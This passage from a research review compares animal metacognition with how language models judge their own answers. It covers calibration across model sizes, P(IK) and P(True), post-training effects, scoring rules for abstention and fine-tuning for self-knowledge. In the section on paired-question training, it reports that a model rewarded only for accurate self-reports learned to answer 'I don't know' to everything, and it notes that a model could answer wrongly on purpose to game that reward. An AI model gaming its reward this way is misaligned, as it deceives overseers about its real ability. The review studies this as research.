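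This explanation can account for the effect of the memory task. Carruthers suggests that an animal rehearses its possible actions in working memory and reacts emotionally to each of them. A second task would interfere with the rehearsal, so the animal would decline less, even though it had never represented its own uncertainty. The 2013 experiment is therefore good evidence that declining takes more than a simple habit, but it does not establish whether the extra process is metacognition. Carruthers's explanation could also account for the capuchins' failures if they feel less anxious about errors, but lower anxiety, like tolerance for risk, does not easily explain why they sometimes decline the wrong trials.

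Subias and colleagues describe a study by Ferrigno and others in which macaques misjudged how well they would do because they relied on indirect cues. In a matching test, such a cue might be how similar the pictures are. People also judge their own knowledge from indirect cues, so relying on them does not rule out metacognition. But it also does not show that the monkey knows it is uncertain, which Perner distinguishes from simply being uncertain.

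This distinction matters less for uncertainty monitoring itself. An animal that feels uneasy mainly when it is likely to be wrong, and declines for that reason, is using a signal of its chance of success, whether or not it represents its own mind. Hampton, who also allows for several mechanisms, writes that metacognition in monkeys takes much mental effort only some of the time. A species could therefore fail one of these tests because it lacks working memory, yet pass another using a simpler mechanism that needs very little working memory.

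## Calibration and self-evaluation as models grow

A monkey reveals its uncertainty only through its behavior, such as declining a trial or setting off for the food dispenser. A language model's confidence is easier to measure because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can ask a question, read off the probability of each answer, and compare the results across small and large models.

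### Probabilities for lettered options

The simplest method uses multiple-choice questions. The researcher labels the options with letters, and the probability the model gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, applied this method to four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models shared a training setup, including 850 billion tokens of text, so they differed mainly in size. On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, expected calibration error fell as model size increased in almost all cases. The largest models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

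These results depended on the format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out an option in full instead of giving its letter, and better when the prompt included five solved examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not help. Like the capuchins, it had a response bias that could hide what it was able to tell apart.

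Another limitation of lettered options is that the model only has to compare them, so it can give 90% to the least implausible of several bad answers. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also showed the models one answer at a time, either the correct one or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether it was true. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

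### Judging a proposed answer

The researchers also used the true-or-false format to have a model evaluate its own answers. They sampled an answer from the model, showed the model the question and this proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They call the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). P(True) is a retrospective judgment, but an unusual one, because the model isn't told whether it or someone else wrote the answer.

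The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short programs, and supplying the last word of a passage. P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 50% without solved examples from the task, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination, which suggests that the model could already separate many right answers from wrong ones but did not assign them suitable probabilities.

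Self-evaluation improved with model size on almost every task. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than the model's answers overall, and this gap widened as the models grew. The widening is limited evidence of better self-evaluation, because the gap can also grow when a model gets more answers right. Suppose a model accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If only 5% of its answers are right, 12% of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of seven points. If half are right, 73% of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of 23 points, although the model judges its answers no better.

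A comparison across models avoids this problem. Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers written by models of every size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge. A large model judging its own answers therefore has a harder task than a small model judging its own, but the large models still separated right answers from wrong ones better.

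Performance also improved when the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one. If three of the five name Thomas Jefferson and one names James Monroe, Monroe is probably wrong. The gain was large on short-answer tasks and smaller on programs and mathematics problems, perhaps because long solutions are hard to compare. Agreement among samples is useful information about the model's uncertainty, but in Hampton's terms it is public, since anyone who saw the samples could count them.

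### Predicting whether it knows

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a prospective judgment. Before proposing an answer, the model estimates the chance that it will answer the question correctly. The models could not do this without training, so Kadavath and colleagues gave them an extra output for the estimate. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, they trained the model on 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushes the estimate towards two-thirds.

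They then used two measures to test whether this training carried over to other tasks. AUROC is the usual name for the discrimination score that compares right answers with errors in pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a model that always estimates 50% scores 0.25. The figures below are for the largest model. The wider training covered the first four tasks but not the school mathematics.

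| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, wider training | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Short programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

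The clearest failure was on the last-word task, where the model trained on trivia gave a low P(IK) to nearly every passage, and its estimates were worse than a constant 50%. On arithmetic, the model ranked the questions very well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated until it was trained on arithmetic too. Transfer improved with model size, and larger models generally had higher AUROC on the new tasks.

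The estimates also responded to information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame. It rose to 78% when a relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question, although the model had never trained on questions with articles attached.

P(IK) could still be measuring how hard a question is in general. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using the trivia questions that only one of them got right.

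| | Average P(IK) where only A was right | Average P(IK) where only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher estimates for the questions it could answer itself, which a shared sense of difficulty could not explain, but the differences were only about six points. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model A predicted B's successes with an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.872 for B itself, and both models predicted A's successes with an AUROC of 0.863. With the right training, another model could therefore predict a model's successes almost as well as the model itself, so most of what P(IK) captured was not exclusive to the model being predicted.

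### Calibration and the accuracy confound

A larger model usually gets more questions right, and this alone can lower its calibration error. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows how much of a size trend this can explain. Shen had eleven instruction-tuned models from three families state their confidence from 0 to 100 alongside each answer. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family on school science questions, with an added column for an imaginary model that has the same accuracy but always states 90%.

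| Parameters | Correct | Calibration error | Calibration error if it always stated 90% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.150 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.655 |

The imaginary model's confidence carries no information about which of its answers are right, yet its calibration error falls about as much as that of the real models. Shen found that the typical stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% regardless of model size. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy had risen closer to that level.

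Calibration error can also fall without any change to the model. A researcher can use questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a more realistic number. Shen proves that if the curve always rises, it does not change the ranking of the answers, and so does not change AUROC. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, such a curve cut the error on the science questions from 0.687 to 0.030, while the model's AUROC remained 0.516, barely above chance.

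Other researchers have found no trend in calibration with model size. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated at every size when they answered directly, and those with under a billion parameters did about as well as the rest.

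One explanation for good calibration is that ordinary training already penalizes miscalibration. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on a certain group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should push it to do so, as long as the adjustment is easy to learn. This requires some estimate of how likely the model is to give a particular answer, but not of whether that answer is correct. A small model that is often wrong can therefore be well calibrated if it spreads its probability over many answers.

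This seems to conflict with the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues found in their own base models, but the tests differed. Kadavath and colleagues used lettered options, which require a model to connect each letter with an answer. Calibration in that format also improved with a few solved examples, so part of the gain with size may have come from handling the format better. Nakkiran and colleagues gave every model five examples and let it answer in its own words.

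Models were overconfident in many of the settings outside the theory, including most of those with instruction-tuned models. Here too, calibration showed little trend with accuracy beyond what follows from arithmetic. A model that is always certain has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, so the maximum possible overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises.

Larger or newer models are not always better calibrated. In Shen's Qwen series, calibration error rose slightly between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters although accuracy improved, probably because the larger model stated higher confidence. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) reports that calibration error fell with size in most families, but that the newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found no steady relation between size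 and calibration within one family. The main gap was between the 70-billion-parameter model and all the smaller ones.

Findings about scale can depend as much on how confidence is measured as on which models are tested. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models expressed in words with the confidence implied by their token probabilities. The correlation between the two measures rose with model size in base models but levelled off in instruction-tuned ones, so a size trend in one measure may not appear in the other.

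### Discrimination across sizes

A model that always states the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 no matter how accurate it becomes, so AUROC is a better guide to self-monitoring than calibration error. In Shen's Qwen2.5 series, AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.655 on the science questions and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. These gains are small next to the change in calibration error. Even the best of these models would give a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in only about two pairs out of three.

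In the same study, the Llama models' AUROC on the science questions hardly changed between 1 and 8 billion parameters, going from 0.531 to 0.538, while accuracy rose from 26% to 76%. From 4 to 12 billion parameters, Gemma 3's AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.640 on TruthfulQA but fell from 0.544 to 0.509 on the science questions. The larger Gemma model got 89% of the science questions right and made only about 137 errors, so its AUROC there is uncertain by nearly 0.03 and the fall could easily be chance. That AUROC is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing which answers were wrong.

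Other studies also found uneven results. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) found that larger models often, but not always, discriminated better between true and false claims, and warns that AUROC can be near chance even when calibration error is low. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters checked its own answers more reliably than one with 1.5 billion, but a DeepSeek model with 8 billion was not similarly reliable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that confidence held up slightly better in larger models within a family when the language of a question or answer varied, though this improvement was often inconsistent across confidence measures.

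In some cases the trend reverses. Kadavath and colleagues tried using the variety of a model's answers as a sign of uncertainty, since a model that knows the answer should keep repeating it. On programming problems this signal became less useful as models grew, because larger models could write many different working programs. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes a study of models that reason at length before answering. In some families, the smallest model separated its right and wrong answers better than the larger ones did, though the study covered only tasks with digits.

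### Checkpoints within one training run

Researchers can also study growth by keeping the number of parameters fixed and looking at checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* with three open models: Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 with 32 billion, and Marin with 8 billion.

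In one experiment, researchers trained a small add-on that let a 7-billion-parameter model state its confidence. An add-on trained on a checkpoint from 10% of the way through the model's training had an AUROC of 0.860 on trivia questions. One trained on the final model reached 0.885, a gain of only 0.025 from ten times as much training text. When the researchers applied the final model's add-on to the early checkpoint, it scored just 0.671, so it relied on features that the checkpoint lacked.

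High scores like these may not show that confidence tracks what the model knows. Common facts tend to be learned early and kept, while obscure ones may never be learned, so the same questions stay easy or hard for much of training. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by applying an early checkpoint's confidence to later checkpoints' answers, without looking at those answers. The copied confidence still had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on trivia. The later checkpoints' own confidence, based on the probability they gave an answer across its different wordings, scored 0.88 to 0.90.

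The researchers then kept only the questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not. Copied confidence can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one on these questions, because it is the same for both. The checkpoints' own confidence was higher for the right answer in roughly 65% of cases for the smaller Olmo model, 63% for Marin and 68% for the larger Olmo, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures weight facts gained and facts lost equally, because otherwise a method could score well by always trusting the later checkpoint. So confidence follows changes in a model's knowledge, but much less closely than the scores on all questions suggest.

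Across all questions, the larger of the two Olmo models had a slightly higher AUROC than the smaller, by about 0.02 on both main question sets. Among the questions where knowledge had changed, it did better on trivia but not on those from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where both models favoured the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

### Metacognitive efficiency

AUROC generally depends on task performance, although a model with constant confidence gets the same AUROC whatever its accuracy. In the earlier sparse-dense example, if the displays are half a unit either side of the boundary and impressions vary with a standard deviation of one unit, a subject that has to answer gets 69% right. If it bases its confidence on how far the impression is from the boundary, its AUROC is 0.66. Moving the displays to one unit from the boundary raises accuracy to 84% and AUROC to 0.80. The subject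 monitors itself in the same way in both cases, but its errors on the easier task usually come from impressions close to the boundary, where its confidence is low.

Metacognitive efficiency corrects for this. Psychologists measure performance on such a task by *d*′, the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of display divided by their standard deviation. It is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Meta-*d*′ is the value of *d*′ that an ideal subject would need in order to separate its right and wrong answers as well as the real subject's confidence does. Efficiency is the ratio

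meta-*d*′ / *d*′.

A ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answer. A subject with an AUROC of 0.66 on the easier task would have a ratio of 0.5, because an ideal subject with half the sensitivity could reach the same AUROC. A ratio above 1 means confidence also reflects something that did not influence the answer.

The ratio is hard to apply to language models. It needs a choice between two alternatives, and an open question such as "Who wrote this novel?" does not offer one. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that forcing open questions into this scheme makes both numbers depend on the same table of confidence and correctness, which holds their ratio near 1 whatever the model is like. He had used the ratio in an earlier version of his work and replaced it with

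*I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness).

Here *H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and *I* is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. A result of 0.3 means the uncertainty falls by 30%.

Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on open questions, so his results cannot show a trend with size, but they do show how much models of similar size can differ. On trivia, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty for a base Llama 3 model and 15% for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, although Llama answered 48% of the questions correctly and Gemma 63%. In earlier versions, Cacioli had reported that less accurate models consistently had more informative confidence. He withdrew this claim after discovering that his automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognize answers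 inside longer sentences. A scorer like that could easily create a false size trend if answer length varied with model size.

Liu and colleagues find a fairly consistent association between size and metacognitive ability, including efficiency, in the studies they review. They add that the association is based on few data points, mostly from models with under 9 billion parameters and large commercial models of undisclosed size. Their discussion of efficiency also relies on Cacioli's uncorrected results. There is therefore little basis for saying whether efficiency rises with size, though discrimination sometimes does.

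### What changes along with size

Models of different sizes often differ in other ways. In Shen's Llama series, the two smaller models come from the 3.2 release and the largest comes from 3.1. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for scale in part of their analysis, because developers often do not publish how they trained their models. This relates calibration to capability, but does not isolate the effect of adding parameters or training text.

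A comparison of two models of the same size suggests that these other differences can be large. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) measured how well models' claims to know an answer matched whether they got it right, using a version of *d*′ in which 0 means no relation. Before any extra training, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.90, while that of the older Qwen1.5 scored 0.21. If neither model were biased towards claiming or denying knowledge, Qwen2.5 would claim to know about 67% of the answers it got right and 33% of those it got wrong, compared with about 54% and 46% for Qwen1.5.

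The Anthropic series is better evidence about size because its four models were trained in the same way on the same amount of text. A larger model still uses more computation per token and learns more facts from the same text, so the series can show that making this kind of model bigger improved its self-evaluation, but not whether the improvement came from better monitoring or from knowing more about the subject. Knowing more helps a model spot errors in any answer, including its own, just as someone who knows more history is better at spotting a wrong date.

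To separate these, researchers could train models of several sizes on identical text, with more than one run at each size, and choose questions so that every model gets the same proportion right. They could then test each model on questions that it answers correctly and another model does not, as Kadavath and colleagues did with two 12-billion-parameter models. If larger models were better at recognising that they could answer these questions, neither higher accuracy nor a shared sense of difficulty would explain the improvement.

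## The effect of training on model self-knowledge

Size is only one influence on how well a model judges its own answers. Developers also use post-training to turn a base model, which has been trained to predict text, into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Neither method changes the number of parameters, so comparing the same model before and after post-training holds size fixed.

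### Probabilities before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains an early comparison of a model before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities for the lettered options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse after post-training. Post-training also greatly improved the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, so the model had not simply become worse at answering questions.

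Reinforcement learning can stop a model's probabilities from measuring its confidence, because it rewards right answers instead of accurate probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. Text prediction rewards it for giving the first answer a probability of 60%. But a model that picks the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always picks the first is right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, even though that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

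Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried asking post-trained models how confident they were. They compared the stated figure with how often the model gave its most common answer in ten attempts. In one version, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the top one. These are GPT-4's calibration errors:

| Questions | Share of ten attempts | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
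|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science exams | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

On trivia, the stated confidence figures were better calibrated but hardly better at identifying which answers to trust. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse at this than its repeated answers. Tian and colleagues showed that a chatbot's stated confidence can be a better guide than its probabilities, but they did not test whether post-training had improved stated confidence, so their results do not contradict OpenAI's finding.

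These models are now several generations old. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive stages of post-training in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers had used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards preferred answers. During this stage, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

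A simple correction called temperature scaling removed most of the difference. It raises the probability of every option to the same power, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Squaring turns 60% and 40% into 69% and 31%, and taking square roots reverses this. Like the curves Shen fitted to stated confidence, temperature scaling changes a model's confidence but largely preserves the order of its answers. After Moon fitted one such power to each model, calibration error differed by at most 0.015 between the two stages, and AUROC by at most 0.016. Preference optimisation had exaggerated the models' confidence without much affecting their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

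The correction doesn't always work so well. It reduced the error of GPT-4's repeated answers on TruthfulQA only from 0.445 to 0.334, probably because the model kept repeating popular misconceptions. Moon's comparison also starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it does not measure the whole change from base model to chatbot. Liu and colleagues consider the overall effect of post-training on metacognition unsettled. One comparison they cite, between base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, comes from the version of Cacioli's work before he corrected the scoring, so it adds little evidence.

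### Why guessing pays

Chatbots sometimes answer when they could admit that they don't know, and inflated probabilities do not explain why. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model answered in all three attempts, giving a different wrong date each time. The disagreement between the dates was a sign of uncertainty.

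Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. A base model cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from a general pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Post-training could teach it to decline those questions, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". Training and selecting models for high scores therefore favours guessing.

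Suppose a model has a 25% chance of being right. With no penalty for errors, a guess earns 0.25 points on average and declining earns nothing, so it should guess. If an error loses one point, a guess is worth

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5 points,

and the model should decline. The break-even rule is the same as for the pigeons and capuchins, with nothing paid for declining. If an error loses *k* points, answering pays when the chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1).

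| Points lost for an error | Value of a guess with a 25% chance | Chance needed for answering to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | Above 0% |
| 1/3 | 0 | Above 25% |
| 1 | −0.5 | Above 50% |
| 4 | −2.75 | Above 80% |

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the four-point penalty to grade products that look up documents before answering.

The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. It also concerns response bias. A model trained under the usual scoring could be very good at telling which of its answers are guesses and still give all of them.

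### Changing the score

Researchers can test the account by telling a model how they will score it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with prompts that stated different penalties, including a loss of 100 points for an error, and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also varied the stated penalty. According to Moon, the penalties only partly changed how often models abstained in the first study and hardly changed it in the second. Moon also summarises a 2026 case study by Kalai and others, in which four frontier models declined to answer more often each time the required confidence rose. Yet when the rule required 75% or 90% confidence, all four scored worse than a model that always declined.

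*I-CALM* (2026) offered models one point for a right answer and 0.4 points for "I don't know", and deducted one point for an error. Under this scoring, answering gives a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above 70%, compared with 50% if declining earns nothing. Moon reports that models in this study responded much more to the reward for declining than to the size of the penalty for errors.

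Moon's own experiment separated the effect of the scoring rule from that of the prompt's wording, and found that models responded to being offered a particular reply but hardly at all to the stakes. When the rule required 75% confidence, models declined 20% of questions on average. They declined 91% when the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it.

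Poor self-knowledge cannot fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, and they still barely followed the rule. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the required confidence to 1 for applying it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, each with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31 and 0.46 but declined to answer about as often when the required confidence changed. A model can therefore follow the arithmetic to some extent when given the probability, yet not apply it to its own answers.

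Training a model under a penalty may affect it more than describing the penalty to it. Moon reports that in a 2025 study by Mohamadi and others, models trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than a separate program that accepted or rejected answers based on their confidence. One model trained to handle several penalties responded only weakly to them.

Moon ran into a similar problem when training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to decline questions when its confidence was below a stated level. The training examples used levels of 50% and 90%. After training, the model answered 31% of questions when the required confidence was 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient level of 30%, which was not in the training examples. When the required confidence was 75%, asking the model to keep its replies short raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 90%. The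 model also chose which questions to answer no better than a policy based on other models' accuracy, so it had probably learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it could answer itself.

### Training on paired questions

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes training aimed at self-knowledge. For each trivia question, the researchers asked the model for the answer in one conversation (the direct question) and whether it knew the answer in another (the meta question). The model could not see its answer when it responded to the meta question, so it had to make something like a prospective judgment.

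They scored the two responses together with

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of its right answers that the model claimed to know, *F* is the share of its wrong answers that it claimed to know, and *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Saying yes more often raises both shares, so this measure largely separates discrimination from response bias. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model claimed to know 58% of the answers it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, a *d*′ of 0.20. After training, the figures were 58% and 23%, a *d*′ of 0.93. It made far fewer false claims to knowledge and kept almost all of the true ones.

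The usual way to train a model is to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect its output. This is awkward when the reward depends on two responses from separate conversations, so the researchers used an evolution strategy. They made a set of copies of the model and added small random changes to the parameters of each one. They scored every copy on the paired questions, then moved the original model towards the changes that had scored well and away from those that had scored badly. In symbols,

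*θ* ← *θ* + *α* × average of (*F*ᵢ × *ε*ᵢ),

where *θ* stands for the parameters, *ε*ᵢ for the random changes in copy *i*, *F*ᵢ for how far that copy's score was above or below average, and *α* for the size of the step. They repeated this over many generations.

The reward combined the two responses:

| Direct answer | Claimed to know | Claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

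If only accurate self-reports are rewarded, a model can score well by answering wrongly on purpose and then denying that it knows the answer. If correct answers are rewarded too, a model that does this earns one point instead of two. When the researchers rewarded only the accuracy of self-reports, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every direct question, which made its self-reports easy to get right. Smaller training steps prevented this collapse, but the model still lost accuracy.

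The researchers also compared the evolution strategy with other ways to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning.

| Training | *d*′ | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% |
| Evolution strategy, reward for right answers only | 0.24 | 44.2% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on self-reports | 0.40 | 38.8% |
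| Calibration fine-tuning | 0.43 | 41.8% |
| Evolution strategy, reward for self-reports only | 0.65 | 35.7% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% |
| Evolution strategy, joint reward | 0.93 | 41.9% |

Training models to answer correctly hardly improved their self-knowledge. The calibration method cut calibration error from 80% to 8% but improved *d*′ much less. GRPO's result shows that self-knowledge does not require an evolution strategy, although GRPO used more than four times as much computation.

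### Training compared with size

The researchers applied the joint reward to several sizes of Qwen2.5 and to an older Qwen1.5 model with 14 billion parameters. They also measured AUROC, using the probability the model gave to "yes" on the meta question as its confidence.

| Model | *d*′ before | *d*′ after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.672 | 0.751 |
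| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.601 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.676 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.713 | 0.771 |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.649 | 0.737 |

Before this training, *d*′ rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 series. Afterwards, the trend disappeared, and the smallest model did about as well as one nine times its size. Much of the original trend therefore reflected something a small model could learn.

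The smallest model improved partly by learning to report confidence it already had. Before training, its AUROC was 0.672, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.63 if confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. Its yes-or-no answers had a *d*′ of only 0.20, so they left out much of the information in its probabilities. After training, its AUROC corresponded to a *d*′ of 0.96, and its yes-or-no answers came close, at 0.93. By this estimate, more than half of the improvement in those answers came from making better use of an existing signal. The 7-billion-parameter model's yes-or-no answers already matched its AUROC before training, so its gain came from a better signal.

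The same calculation changes the comparison between the two 14-billion-parameter models. Qwen1.5 began with a much lower *d*′ than Qwen2.5, but its AUROC was only 0.06 lower. Its main weakness was in the yes-or-no answers.

### New questions, facts and languages

A model could do well on the original test by learning which trivia topics it tends to know. The researchers therefore tested the trained models on three other question sets without further training, and *d*′ rose on all of them. For the smallest model, *d*′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, from 0.19 to 0.79 on NQ Open, and from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions. The gain was smaller on school science problems that required reasoning, from 0.08 to 0.22.

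The researchers also tested whether a model could report on its knowledge of facts it had just learned. They taught the smallest model answers to questions about invented events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its *d*′ on the invented material rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised self-reports on that material. Because the events were invented, earlier familiarity with them cannot explain the rise. But the model had studied only half of the question-and-answer pairs, so if the test mixed studied and unstudied questions, recognising a question would have helped it judge whether it knew the answer.

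The test format mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers dropped the meta question and allowed "I don't know" as an answer, the 3-billion-parameter model answered or declined appropriately on 78% of questions, up from 60%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 60% to 67%, while the largest Qwen2.5 model fell from 85% to 83%.

Training used only English, but the smallest model's *d*′ also rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean, and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. These gains in discrimination did not make its self-reports reliable, because it still had a strong bias towards saying yes. In Chinese it got only 6% of the questions right but, judging by its published scores, claimed to know the answer to more than 85% of them.

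### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward confidence on a finer scale than yes or no. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains and grades models with a score based on a required confidence level, *τ*. A right answer earns 1 − *τ*, an error loses *τ*, and declining earns zero. When *τ* is 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and an error loses 0.85. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *τ* on average.

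To see how such a score could reward calibration, suppose training picks *τ* at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* is higher. Averaged over all levels, its expected reward is

*pq* − *q*²/2,

which is greatest when *q* = *p*. A model with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.03 points on average if it states 25%, and loses 0.18 if it states 90%. Honest confidence is the best policy at every level of knowledge.

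This reward is half of the model's correctness (1 or 0) minus its Brier score. Both parts are necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, much like the model that learned to say "I don't know" to everything. With correctness included, that strategy earns nothing, while a right answer with full confidence earns half a point.

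Liu and colleagues report that models' stated confidence matched their internal uncertainty more closely when reinforcement learning also rewarded metacognitive accuracy. This match is called faithfulness, and it does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong date every time with high stated confidence is faithful but badly calibrated.

### Reasoning training and confident errors

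The evidence so far suggests that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are no better than other models at noticing their mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that in the study by Sha and others of digit tasks, mentioned earlier, long reasoning improved performance but made accurate self-assessment harder. Training smaller models on a large model's reasoning also weakened their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In another study they review, by Barkan and others, reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models did.

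One possible cause is that a long argument can make a wrong answer look well supported. Liu and colleagues cite findings that reasoning models sometimes reinforce their errors when reflecting on them, and often barely change their confidence. Even so, reasoning could leave users with fewer confident errors overall by improving accuracy.

The effect of training on how often a model declines to answer is harder to measure, because a reasoning model may trail off without saying that it is declining. For one reasoning version of OLMo 3, Moon's main grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an explicit abstention in the first sentence counted 1%.

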